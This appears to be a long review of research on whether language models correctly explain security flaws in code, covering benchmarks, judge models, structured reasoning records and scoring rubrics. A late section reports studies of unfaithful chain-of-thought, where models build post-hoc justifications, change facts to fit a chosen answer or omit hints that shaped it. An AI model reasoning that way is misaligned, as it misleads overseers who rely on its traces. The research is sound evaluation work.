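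The gap is larger in the F1 scores. Detection F1, which uses the verdict alone, was about 60% to 65% for stronger models such as Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Their reasoning F1, which uses the rule above, was about 29% to 50%. To see how one turns into the other, suppose a model flags 80 of the 114 vulnerable samples and 70 of the patched ones:

Detection F1 = 2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 70 + 34) = 0.61

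If only 50 of the 80 explanations match, the other 30 flaws count as missed:

Reasoning F1 = 2 × 50 / (2 × 50 + 70 + 64) = 0.43

A program that always answered "vulnerable" would beat the stronger models on detection F1, but its reasoning F1 would be zero because it explains nothing. Llama 3.1 8B came close to doing the same, calling more than 80% of the vulnerable samples vulnerable but giving the right cause for fewer than 10%. At least seven in eight of its correct detections therefore came with a wrong explanation.

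Lu and colleagues also counted the pairs in which the explanations for both versions matched, and no model reached 30%. That percentage is a share of all pairs, including those in which the model never found the flaw, so it doesn't support their conclusion that a model that identifies a flaw fails to understand the patch more than 70% of the time. For example, a model that explains half of the vulnerable versions correctly and gets both versions right in 28% of pairs understood the patch in 56% of the cases where it found the flaw.

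### Rewriting the code without changing what it does

A semantics-preserving rewrite changes how code looks but not how it behaves. In the running example, an evaluator could rename `store_name` to `f1` and `buf` to `x`, then add a loop that never runs. A long name would still overflow the buffer, so a good explanation should still hold after the rewrite.

Lu and colleagues tried this on 100 programs from Juliet, the suite of synthetic test programs, because automatic rewriting of real projects could easily change the flaw. They removed comments and names that gave away the answer, then applied 26 kinds of rewrite while leaving the lines that cause the flaw untouched. Every rewritten program had to compile, and two people checked that its behaviour was the same. These are the reasoning F1 scores for five of the ten models, before and after the rewrites:

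| Model | Basic prompt | Prompt with CWE type |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.1% → 72.1% | 88.7% → 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0% → 57.8% | 86.7% → 71.1% |
| Grok-4 | 69.2% → 23.6% | 92.8% → 72.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% → 22.9% | 96.0% → 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% → 24.1% | 51.5% → 57.8% |

Across all ten models, the basic-prompt score fell by an average of 26.7 percentage points, half of its original value of about 53%. Naming the CWE type reduced the loss to 14.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4 improved with that prompt, and its answers show that it recognised the inserted changes as artificial.

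The fall in scores does not prove that the models rely only on surface clues in the code. A model may have memorized Juliet's original programs, in which case rewriting them would remove that advantage along with the surface clues. Unused code also makes a program longer and harder for anyone to follow. The two sets differ slightly too. The published recall figures imply 50 vulnerable programs before the rewrites and 52 after, but this difference is far too small to halve the scores.

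### Where the reasoning goes wrong

To see what the mistakes were, Lu and colleagues read the flawed explanations among 400 responses and sorted them into 12 types in four groups. The examples here apply the groups to the running example:

| Group | Types of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Analysing the wrong part of the code | Discussing `puts` and ignoring `strcpy` |
| Code structure and meaning | Misreading data flow, control flow, the logic within one function, or the logic across functions | Missing that `handle_request` returns before the copy when the name is long |
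| Logic | Ignoring contrary evidence, mistaking a surface feature for the cause, assuming something false, or contradicting itself | Calling the patched program vulnerable just because it contains `strcpy` |
| Text generation | Inventing code, building far-fetched attacks, or repeating generic points | Describing a call to `free` that the program does not contain |

GPT-5 then classified all 2,846 mismatched explanations. Its labels had agreed fairly well with the human ones on the manual sample (Cohen's kappa of 0.72). Every model made errors about code and errors of logic most often, and invented code less often. Many explanations contained several errors, and one error could lead to another. For example, a model that misread the `if` in `handle_request` would start its argument about `strcpy` from a false premise.

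This suggests that checking for made-up variables and functions, which is easy to automate, would catch only a minority of bad explanations. Most describe real code but draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### Newer models and human graders

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. Lu and colleagues later ran two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, that could search the repository for more code. With the basic prompt, the agents reached reasoning F1 scores of 78.5% and 81.4%, much higher than the 29% to 50% above. A good part of the rise could come from easier samples, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 70% without any tools on a second set of 114 samples taken from SVEN.

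*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, published in April 2026, reports even better results. It had people, rather than a judge model, grade 986 explanations from four small, fairly recent models. They gave two points for the correct type, location and root cause, one point if the location was wrong or the cause incomplete, and none for a wrong type or a fundamentally mistaken explanation. They gave full marks to 928 (94%). On a separate grade for completeness, which also required an attack route or a suggested repair, 89% received full marks.

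There are two reasons to discount the 94%. The test includes only vulnerable code, so no model could lose marks for reporting a flaw in safe code. The graded sample also seems to include few cases where a model missed the flaw. GPT-4.1 Mini called 24% of the functions safe, yet 91% of its graded explanations got full marks. An explanation of why a vulnerable function is safe can't identify the root cause, so the graders either saw few such explanations or marked some of them generously.

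### When one flaw has several valid explanations

A reference explanation describes a flaw in one way, but other descriptions may also be correct. In the running example, one reviewer might blame `handle_request` for passing on a name of any length, while another might blame `store_name` for copying it without a limit, and both would be describing the same overflow. A judge given only the first explanation as a reference might reject the second.

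Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ChainVul*, address this with a Root Cause Chain, which records what every correct explanation must include and leaves out the details of any one path through the program. A chain has two parts. The key statements are the lines needed to trigger the flaw. The key conditions state where the dangerous value comes from (the source), how it travels (the propagation) and where it does damage (the sink). A chain for the vulnerable version of the running example might be:

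- **Source:** `name` can have 16 characters or more.
- **Propagation:** `handle_request` passes it to `store_name` without checking its length.
- **Sink:** `strcpy` copies it into the 16-byte `buf`.

A model could match the chain by working forwards from line 10 or backwards from line 6. A model that blamed a memory leak would not match it.

An example in the ChainVul paper shows why the explanation matters even when the verdict, line and CWE type are all right. A function in a mail program asks for a block of memory, can receive a null pointer instead, and later uses that pointer. One of the lines that uses it also uses a second pointer, from another source, that could be null too. A report about the second pointer would get all three right but describe a different flaw from the one the patch fixed.

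The benchmark has 1,000 samples. GPT-5.3-Codex extracted the chains with the help of a program-analysis tool, and three people checked 100 of them. The conditions were correct in 98% of those 100, and the chains contained 87.8% of the key statements that the reviewers had found independently.

Key statements vary more than the conditions do, depending on which model extracts them. When Sun and colleagues had three models extract chains for the same 93 flaws, the lists of key statements overlapped only moderately, with pairwise F1 scores of 68% to 74%. The plain-language descriptions of the cause were consistent in 94% to 96% of comparisons. Yet a report must cite every key statement to count as a match. In the mail program, the null pointer can cause a crash at either of two lines. The sink condition accepts either line, but the list of key statements includes both, so a correct report that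 traced only one of the crashes would fail under the published rule.

### How reliable the judge is

Lu and colleagues had two people check 400 of GPT-5's marks, and they agreed with 94.75%. GPT-5 was wrong in 9% of its rejections but only 1.5% of its acceptances, so its errors make the models look slightly worse than they are. If the same error rates held among the 2,394 correct verdicts, about 65 of the 725 mismatches would really be matches, and about 25 of the matches would really be mismatches. The share of correct verdicts with a wrong cause would then fall from 30.3% to about 28.6%, so the main finding would still hold.

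The judge did less well in ChainVul, which used GPT-5.5. Sun and colleagues compared its decisions with human ones on 400 reports, including 100 that GPT-5.5 had written. On those 100, the judge agreed with people 78% of the time. Accepting every report as a match would have agreed 58% of the time, so matching against the chain helped. GPT-5.5 may have done worse than GPT-5 did for Lu and colleagues because it had to check a list of statements and conditions, where a single mistake changes the result, while GPT-5 gave one overall opinion.

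The 58% figure implies that about 42% of GPT-5.5's reports did not describe the known flaw, so describing the wrong flaw is still a common error among newer models in 2026. Some of those reports may describe real flaws that are missing from the chain.

An agreement rate also depends on who wrote the reference. GPT-5 wrote the reference reports for Lu and colleagues' wider collection of 4,998 CVEs, each from several sources of evidence. A manual audit of 100 reports found that the evidence supported all of them. But if a reference contains a mistake that the judge would also make, the judge will agree with it, and only a person who goes back to the code will notice. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* tests a judge another way, by planting known errors in sound reasoning and counting how many the judge finds.

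An explanation that matches the known cause does not prove that the model reached its verdict that way. A model may label code vulnerable because it contains a `strcpy` call and then write a plausible account of the overflow, and the judge sees only the explanation. Testing the same model on the patched version, where the `strcpy` call is still present, can help detect this.

### Replacing the explanation with multiple-choice questions

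Li, Branco and colleagues (2025) use no judges in *SV-TrustEval-C*. They criticise SecLLMHolmes for having few scenarios and for relying mainly on sentence similarity. The second criticism is only partly fair, since GPT-4 had one of the three votes. Their benchmark has 9,401 multiple-choice questions about C programs derived from Juliet, covering 82 CWE types. A program generates the questions and the correct answers from the structure of the code.

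There are five kinds of question. The table shows what each might ask about the running example, followed by the share that the two strongest models answered correctly without worked examples:

| Kind | Question | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data flow | Does changing `name` affect the call to `strcpy`? | 60.6% | 63.2% |
| Control flow | Does changing the length check affect the call to `store_name`? | 65.2% | 74.0% |
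| Counterfactual | After a given change, does the program work safely, stop doing its job, or overflow? | 41.6% | 45.2% |
| Goal-driven | Which option removes the overflow and keeps the program working? | 31.2% | 2.7% |
| Predictive | What happens in this altered version: no flaw, CWE-787, or another weakness? | 19.6% | 28.9% |

The models did fairly well on questions about how parts of a program affect each other, but poorly on questions about what a change means for security. Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on matching patterns than on logic. Their consistency score is the share of these questions for which the model correctly answered both the question itself and a simple question about whether the code is vulnerable. A model with low accuracy gets a low score even if its reasoning is consistent, so the score adds little evidence for that conclusion.

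Some of the scores point to a problem with the format. The prompts offer four choices, so random answers would score about 25%, but Llama scored 2.7% on the goal-driven questions, so something must have drawn it to a wrong option. Worked examples lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score on the same questions from 31.2% to 1.5% and raised Llama's to 29.1%. Swings this large are hard to explain by changes in how well a model understands code.

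The test also limited each answer to 50 tokens, which left the models almost no room to reason before choosing. Li and colleagues left out OpenAI's o1, a model built to reason at length, because of its cost. The results therefore describe quick answers from models of 2024 or earlier. Fixed options make the marking exact, but they also show the model which relationship to consider. A model could correctly answer that `name` affects the `strcpy` call, yet fail to check how long `name` can be when it reviews the program on its own.

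## Checking a reasoning trace step by step

Comparing an explanation with the known cause checks the conclusion of the reasoning but not the steps leading to it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge model checks agreement on the root cause and not the correctness of every intermediate step. For example, a model might explain the vulnerable version of the running example by saying that `handle_request` makes sure that `name` is not null, then passes it on without limiting its length, so `strcpy` writes past the end of `buf`. The judge would probably accept this explanation because the cause is right, but the program contains no null check, and a developer who believed that step would wrongly assume that the program guards against a null `name`.

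Step-by-step checking compares each claim with the code and with the model's other claims. It needs no reference explanation, so it also works on code whose flaws nobody has found yet.

### Two experts read four models' explanations

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, by Hu, Ahir and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, starts with a manual audit. Four models judged 64 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions from SVEN, all involving use-after-free (CWE-416), and explained their verdicts in free text. Two security experts read every answer.

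| Model | Accuracy | Patched functions flagged | Both versions flagged | Correct CWE | Vague claims about unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 49% | 44% | 16% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 38% | 33% | 13% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 46% | 42% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 74% | 58% | 3% | 22% |

The paper's text says that models flagged both versions in up to 80% of pairs, but its table puts the highest figure at 58%.

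Accuracy and the false positive rate imply that the models flagged about 56% to 69% of the vulnerable functions. They named use-after-free in only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions, so at least roughly three in four of their correct "vulnerable" verdicts named another weakness. Overlap between CWE entries could explain some of these mismatches.

Between a fifth and a third of answers relied on information missing from the prompt, such as the behaviour of a function defined elsewhere. For example, Sonnet 5 classified one Linux kernel function as safe on the grounds that the kernel always passes it a valid argument. That may be true, but nothing in the prompt showed it.

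Sonnet 5 also cited outside knowledge in 44% of its answers, and the experts judged 61% of those claims wrong. The other three models cited such knowledge in 2% of answers or fewer. In one disputed case, Sonnet 5 flagged both versions of the kernel function `kvm_ioctl_create_device` and cited CVE-2019-6974. Hu and colleagues count this as an error because they regard that CVE as a reference-counting defect, not a use-after-free. However, the public CVE record describes a reference-counting mistake in this function that leads to a use-after-free, so the citation was more accurate than they judged it to be.

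The paper's main finding is that about 60% of correct verdicts come with fabricated or unverifiable claims. The table, which covers all answers rather than just correct ones, gives that figure little support. Only Sonnet 5 could reach 60%. It made wrong outside claims in 27% of its answers and vague ones in 34%, which total 61% only if no answer had both.

### Turning an explanation into a record

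Hu and colleagues built VERA to make such claims checkable. It has the model fill in a fixed form called a Structured Reasoning Record, which treats a memory flaw as a sequence of states. A piece of memory starts as null, becomes allocated when the program requests it, and becomes freed when the program releases it. Use-after-free means using freed memory, a double free means releasing freed memory again, and a memory leak means losing the last pointer to memory that is still allocated.

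VERA covers these three weaknesses, null pointer dereferences and unreleased resources such as open files. It does not cover the running example, where the problem is the size of the buffer and not its state. The paper uses another function, shown here slightly simplified:

```c
 1  /* takes the key out of the index; frees nothing */
 2  void cache_remove(cache_t *c, int id);
 3
 4  void evict_entry(cache_t *c, int id) {
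 5      entry_t *e = cache_lookup(c, id);
 6      if (e == NULL)
 7          return;
 8      cache_remove(c, id);          /* removes e */
 9      if (--e->refs == 0) {
10          free(e->name);
11          free(e);
12      }
13      audit_log("evicted %d: %s", id, e->name);
14  }
```

Line 9 lowers a count of how many parts of the program still use the entry. If the count reaches zero, lines 10 and 11 free the entry's name and the entry itself, and line 13 then reads both. The comment on line 8 is misleading, because `cache_remove` leaves the entry in memory. A model that trusts the comment might conclude that line 8 frees `e` and that line 9 is the use-after-free. Its record would look like this:

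| Block of the record | What the model wrote | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: pointers and memory operations | `cache_lookup` allocates `e`, `cache_remove` frees it, line 9 uses it | Lines 10 and 11 free memory, line 13 uses it |
| State changes on each path | `e` becomes freed on line 8 and line 9 uses it | `e` becomes freed on line 11, only if the count reaches zero, and line 13 uses it |
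| Weakness check | CWE-416 present | CWE-416 present |
| Conclusion | vulnerable | vulnerable |

The verdict and the CWE type are right. But a developer who followed the record might move the call to `cache_remove` to the end of the function, and line 13 would still read freed memory.

### Eight kinds of error

VERA looks for eight kinds of error, each with its own check. Most checks are fixed rules that use a parser, a program that reads the structure of code without compiling it. Language models handle the questions that rules cannot settle.

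| Check | Error it looks for | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Variables or memory operations that are missing or invented, or a wrong starting state | Rules |
| Assumptions | Claims that rest on guesses about unseen code or project conventions | Language model |
| Paths | Steps on an execution path that the record never listed | Rules |
| Dead code | Steps that cite code that can never run, such as a block under `if (0)` | Rules |
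| Coverage | Steps that skip an operation on a variable they track | Rules |
| Transitions | State changes that do not follow from the operation, or come in the wrong order | Rules |
| Aliases | Two pointers to the same memory, with only one marked as freed | Language model |
| Verdict | A conclusion that the steps do not support or that contradicts them | Mostly rules |

In the `evict_entry` record, the scope check flags the missing operations on lines 10, 11 and 13. The assumptions check flags the guess about `cache_remove`, and the transitions check flags the change to "freed" on line 8. The verdict check should find nothing wrong, because the conclusion follows from the false steps.

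VERA gives a warning when the answer depends on code outside the prompt. A record with any definite failure gets a "major errors" result, even if its verdict is right.

Some checks are narrower than their names suggest. As Hu and colleagues describe it, the paths check only confirms that every path used in the steps appears in the record's own list of paths, so a model that invented a branch and also listed it would pass.

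To test whether the eight kinds cover the errors models make, Hu and colleagues had three judge models list any faults they saw in 3,000 records, without showing them the categories. The judges listed 41,365 faults, and all but 21 fitted the eight kinds. But the judges were reading a form with fields for paths and steps, which makes them more likely to report missing paths and steps. DeepSeek-V3 listed about 20,900 faults, twice as many as either GPT-4.1 or Mistral Large.

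### Planting errors to test the judge

Nobody has a large set of records with every reasoning error marked, so Hu and colleagues made one by deliberately adding errors to records, a method called mutation testing. A program makes one known change to each record, such as deleting a step, reversing two state changes, dropping a link between two pointers or flipping the verdict. The test used 13 kinds of change and about 2,800 altered records, all originally written by Sonnet 5.

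Recall is the share of planted errors that the intended check catches. The false alarm rate is how often a check reports an error when the planted one belongs to a different check. For comparison, a language model ran the same checks on the same records with no fixed rules. These are the ranges across the five weakness types, with recall first and false alarms second:

| Check | VERA's rules | GPT-4.1 alone | Mistral Large alone |
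|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 53–68%, 0% | 53–75%, 3–15% | 98–100%, 0–2% |
| Paths | 100%, 0% | 68–75%, 0–3% | 99–100%, 9–26% |
| Dead code | 44–91%, 0% | 20–35%, 0% | 100%, 15–22% |
| Coverage | 59–71%, 0% | 10–44%, 2–11% | 94–100%, 0–1% |
| Transitions | 100%, 1–5% | 0–50%, 5–16% | 100%, 0–1% |
| Verdict | 100%, 0–2% | 86–100%, 0% | 89–100%, 14–19% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that VERA matches or beats the model-only judge on every rule-based check. That holds for most checks against GPT-4.1, but Mistral Large caught far more scope and coverage errors than VERA's rules did, with almost no false alarms. The paper's text reports 91.5% recall for VERA on coverage, while its table shows 59% to 71%. VERA was clearly better than Mistral on paths, dead code and verdicts, where Mistral raised many false alarms. VERA's rules also give the same result every time, which no language model guarantees.

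VERA's low false alarm rates are weak evidence that it rarely faults ordinary records wrongly, because Hu and colleagues preferred base records in which VERA had found no error and left any existing errors out of the scoring. A record that has already passed a fixed rule will usually pass it again after an unrelated change. The test does show how well VERA catches planted errors.

The two checks that rely on language models vary widely with the model:

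| Check | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 20–47%, 4–9% | 41–55%, 9–14% | 90–100%, 0–12% |
| Aliases | 17–33%, 3–8% | 17–83%, 13–25% | 50–100%, 1–6% |

Hu and colleagues consider both checks unreliable and left them out of their later analysis. Mistral's results are better than that judgement suggests, at least for assumptions. The alias percentages mostly match simple fractions such as one in six or one in four, so they probably come from only a few planted errors. Aliases are also hard to check because two pointers may come to share memory in code outside the prompt.

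Leaving out the assumptions check matters because an unsupported assumption was the original mistake in `evict_entry`. False information in the prompt can do much more damage. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models PrimeVul functions with notes from a program-analysis tool, some deliberately false. False notes that a missing check was present lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points, but false notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

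### Errors behind right and wrong verdicts

Hu and colleagues then ran VERA on real records from six models, covering 851 pairs of functions. If sound reasoning leads to right answers, records with correct verdicts should have fewer errors. The six rule-based checks found almost no difference:

| Check | Error rate, correct verdicts | Error rate, wrong verdicts | Same error in both versions of a pair |
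|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 51% | 48% | 44% |
| Paths | 23% | 22% | 13% |
| Dead code | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Coverage | 31% | 31% | 15% |
| Transitions | 39% | 39% | 23% |
| Verdict | 64% | 59% | 50% |

One conclusion drawn from these numbers is that models are often right for the wrong reasons. But the numbers would be the same if the errors in the reasoning had little to do with the verdict, and several things make this explanation plausible.

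The test uses pairs of code versions, and models often give both versions the same verdict. One verdict is then right and the other wrong, but the two reasoning traces are nearly identical. An error that appears in both traces counts once among the right verdicts and once among the wrong ones, so the error rates for the two groups come out close to equal whether or not the error matters.

VERA also flags errors in almost every record. In one comparison, VERA and another judge both flagged errors in the same 91% of records, so VERA alone flagged at least that many. When nearly every record fails, the result cannot separate good reasoning from bad. Other ways of marking explanations give much lower failure rates. Lu and colleagues found a wrong cause behind 30.3% of correct verdicts. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, human graders gave a zero for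 correctness to 1.2% of Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations and 6.8% of GPT-4.1 Mini's. Their rubric had fewer grounds for deducting marks than VERA's eight checks.

The errors VERA checks for also differ greatly in importance. A model that blamed line 8 for the flaw in `evict_entry` would fail the scope check, but so would one that correctly traced the flaw from line 11 to line 13 and forgot to list the `free` on line 10. The second model's account would still be useful to a developer.

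Some of the errors are serious. In one record, Sonnet 5's trace set a pointer to null and dereferenced it in the next step, yet its verdict was that the function had no null pointer dereference. The verdict check caught the contradiction, but a judge model that read the analysis as a whole credited it with tracing all the relevant paths.

Hu and colleagues report that this kind of judge missed 86.8% of the errors that VERA found. That figure treats every VERA flag as correct. The judge also read free-text answers, while VERA checked records that the models wrote separately. An unlisted path is an error in a record but can't occur in prose that has no list of paths. The paper's agreement figures imply that the judge missed at most 59% to 78% of the records that VERA flagged, depending on the judge model. The 86.8% figure may count individual checks instead of records.

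All six models also gave the same wrong verdict on 140 of the 1,468 functions they all judged, flagging 103 safe functions and missing 37 vulnerable ones. VERA found an error in 98% of the 103, not far above its usual rate. The verdict check failed in 82% of them, compared with around 60% overall, so these functions seem to produce more contradictions than most. Hu and colleagues attribute the wrong verdicts to code that merely looks dangerous, but some of the 103 might contain real flaws that nobody has recorded.

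Missing code explains another part of the pattern. For unreleased resources (CWE-772), the models flagged 75% of the real leaks but also 73% of the safe functions. Checking that a program eventually closes a file often requires seeing the code that runs after the function returns. When the prompt didn't include the code that releases the resource, models tended to assume a leak, and some invented steps to support that verdict.

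To decide between the two readings, an evaluator could have experts read a sample of the flagged records and judge whether each error affects the conclusion. The evaluator could also show the model its errors and see whether its verdicts improve. Liu and Gao did something similar with the tool's notes. A model checked each note against the code in a separate call and then received the notes it had rejected. When the notes falsely said that the code was protected, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which was not statistically significant. Catching a false step can therefore improve a verdict, at least when the step comes from outside the model.

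### Errors that come from the form

A record requires more information than most explanations contain, so a model could understand the flaw and still fill in the record badly. The paper has some evidence of this. Records that failed the coverage check came from functions with 1.66 times as many loops and 1.52 times as many null checks as functions without errors. More complicated code is harder to understand, but it also requires more rows in the record. Nemotron, one of the six models, failed to produce a readable record in 25.4% of attempts, while the others failed in less than 3%.

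In a preliminary experiment, Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat predict what short Python programs would print. They checked 337 of its claims about the programs' structure, and all were correct. When the same model audited 30 PrimeVul pairs, its statements about the code were almost always correct, and its mistakes were omissions and poor judgements. VERA's scope and coverage checks test for omissions, so its results partly agree with Liu and Gao's. But the finding that models seldom misread code is hard to reconcile with the 39% of records that failed VERA's transitions check.

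Making a model fill in a form can also worsen its verdicts. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, deepseek-chat judged 10 of those 30 pairs correctly. When it had to work through a checklist of possible problems, it judged five or six correctly, because it called more functions safe after finishing the list. This result comes from one model and a small sample.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested how requiring answers in JSON, a common format with named fields, affects accuracy on hard mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89% with or without the requirement. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 89% to 53%, largely because its answers ran out of space, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 62% to 34%. Letting the two weaker models reason freely before writing the JSON recovered 80% to 87% of the loss.

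How an evaluator imposes the format also affects accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that just asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Software that blocks output in any other format lowered accuracy by 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B but only 1.2 for Qwen3-8B. Hu and colleagues probably did not use such software, at least for Nemotron, since so many of its records were unreadable.

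None of these experiments used VERA's form, and results from mathematics may not carry over to code review. But they suggest an easy control, in which each model writes its analysis freely and then copies it into the record. If the error rate fell sharply, the form caused some of the original errors.

### Writing the reasoning as a graph

Lu and colleagues designed a different format for DAGVul, a method for training models to explain vulnerabilities. The model writes its reasoning as a directed acyclic graph, a set of steps joined by arrows that never loop back. Each step is a fact copied from the code, an inference or a conclusion. An inference must cite the earlier steps it uses and name the kind of analysis, such as data flow. For the vulnerable running example, the graph might be:

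```
Step 1  fact        buf holds 16 bytes
Step 2  fact        handle_request receives name from outside
Step 3  fact        handle_request passes name to store_name unchecked
Step 4  inference   name can have any length (Steps 2, 3; data flow)
Step 5  inference   strcpy can write more than 16 bytes (Steps 1, 4; size limits)
Step 6  conclusion  vulnerable (Step 5)
```

For the patched version, the length check would become a fact, and the graph would end in a different type of conclusion, that an existing protection makes the code safe. A model therefore has to give a reason for "safe" as well as for "vulnerable".

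DAGVul scores two properties of a graph. The first is whether the graph is closed, meaning that every line of reasoning that starts from a fact reaches a conclusion. A program can check this. The second is whether the conclusion matches the known cause, which a judge model decides. Neither score depends on whether the facts match the code. If Step 1 wrongly gave the size of `buf` as 8 bytes, the graph would still be closed and its conclusion would still be right. VERA compares the record with the code but does not make the model cite the reasons for each step, so the two formats would complement each other.

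Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write these graphs, rewarding it for closing them and for reaching the right conclusion. Training raised the share of closed graphs from 32.9% to 73.3%. On 114 samples from SVEN, the trained model's reasoning F1 was 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for the untrained model reasoning step by step. The difference is small for a test of this size. Asking for a graph without training lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 60.4% but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 70.7% to 74.6%. The format may therefore help stronger models more, as Fan's results would suggest.

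### Does the trace show how the model decided?

Even if every step in a trace is correct, the trace might not describe how the model reached its verdict. The model may have reacted to the `strcpy` call and worked out the overflow afterwards. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of unfaithful trace. In post-hoc reasoning, the model builds the steps to justify an answer it has already chosen. In a spurious chain, the steps sound coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer.

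*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 leading models and one baseline for post-hoc reasoning, using thousands of question pairs such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. Some models regularly gave the same answer to both and changed their arguments to fit, for example by giving the same film two different release dates. This happened in 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

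A model behaves similarly when it flags both the vulnerable and the patched version of the running example, with a new argument each time. The comparison is limited because a patched program can have a second flaw, whereas X and Y cannot each be bigger than the other. Models also give matching verdicts on code pairs far more than 13% of the time, and many of those matches probably come from the model misunderstanding the code rather than hiding a reason.

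How much a reasoning trace reveals seems to depend on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations while it was still writing. On multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the classifiers could often predict the answer from the start, long before it was clear from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged in the activations and the text at closer to the same pace, especially in DeepSeek-R1. Spotting an unchecked `strcpy` is closer to recall, while connecting it with a length check in another function takes several steps. If the pattern holds for code, a trace would be more informative about the second task, but Boppana and colleagues did not test code.

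A trace can be faithful even if it leaves something out. One common test puts a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, and calls the trace unfaithful if the hint changes the answer and the trace never mentions it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found that this test judged at least 80% of the traces it examined unfaithful. Other tests passed many of the same traces, more than half for some models. One model was also much more likely to mention the professor when given several attempts, reaching about 90%, but hints hidden in the formatting still went unmentioned. Similarly, VERA's omission errors may mark incomplete accounts as well as wrong ones.

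Evaluators may not see the full trace. A record like VERA's is part of the final answer, which a model may write after reasoning that the evaluator never sees. By contrast, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI provided the raw chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol for its evaluation.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid the need to look inside the model. They ask whether an explanation helps someone else predict what the model will do next. A second model sees the first model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a similar one, both with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

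gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. Across 18 models, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and a model's own explanations helped more than those written by another model. Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every predictor. The questions covered topics such as medical diagnosis and income, not code.

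Vulnerable and patched pairs would suit this test well. Suppose a model labels the running example vulnerable, with the explanation that `handle_request` never limits the length of `name`. That explanation implies that the patched version, which does limit it, is safe. If the model labels the patched version vulnerable too, the missing limit probably did not decide its first verdict.

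## Combining verdict, weakness, location and explanation in one score

A benchmark that asks for a verdict, a CWE type, a location and an explanation can mark each one separately. Its builders can publish the four marks or combine them into a single score. A single score makes models easier to rank, but the same four marks can put different models first depending on how they are combined.

### Five responses under four rubrics

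Suppose five models review the vulnerable version of the running example. The answer key lists the verdict as "vulnerable", the weakness as CWE-787, the location as line 6 of `store_name`, and the cause as the missing limit on the length of `name`.

| Response | Verdict | Type | Location | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | vulnerable | CWE-121 | line 6 | Nothing limits the length of `name`, so a long one overflows `buf` |
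| B | vulnerable | CWE-787 | line 6 | `strcpy` adds a newline, so a 15-character name overflows `buf` |
| C | safe | CWE-787 | line 6 | A long name would overflow `buf`, but callers will only send short ones |
| D | vulnerable | CWE-416, CWE-401, CWE-476, CWE-787 | line 6 | A use-after-free, a memory leak, a null pointer dereference, and an overflow from a long name |
| E | vulnerable | none | none | none |

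A loses only the mark for type, because the key requires an exact match. B gets the cause wrong, since `strcpy` adds no newline and a 15-character name fits. C finds the flaw but calls the code safe. D lists the real flaw with three invented ones.

Four rubrics turn these answers into scores:

- Equal points: one point for each correct part. A list of types is correct if it contains the one in the key.
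- All parts required: one point if all four parts are correct, otherwise zero, with the same rule for lists.
- Weighted: 2 points for the verdict, 1 for the type, 2 for the location and 5 for the explanation, minus 2 for each invented weakness.
- In order: one point each for verdict, type, location and explanation, stopping at the first error. Only the first type in a list counts.

| Response | Equal points (of 4) | All parts required (of 1) | Weighted (of 10) | In order (of 4) |
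|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

D comes first under two rubrics, although three of its four findings are false. A developer would probably learn the most from A, but only the weighted rubric puts A first. The weighted rubric also ranks C second, even though someone who reads only the reports marked "vulnerable" would never see C. If that rubric gave no points to responses with the wrong verdict, C would score zero and A would still come first.

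The in-order rubric ranks B first because a strict comparison of CWE numbers ended A's scoring early. Wrongly marking an early part as incorrect removes the credit for everything after it, so the parts that evaluators can mark reliably should come first. The verdict is easy to mark, but the CWE number is harder because several can fit the same flaw.

### Separate scores

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *VulDetectBench*, gave 17 models five tasks on C and C++ code and scored each task separately:

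| Task | What the model must do | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Say whether the code is vulnerable | 1,000 |
| 2 | Choose the type from five options | 500 |
| 3 | Name the data objects and functions involved | 100 |
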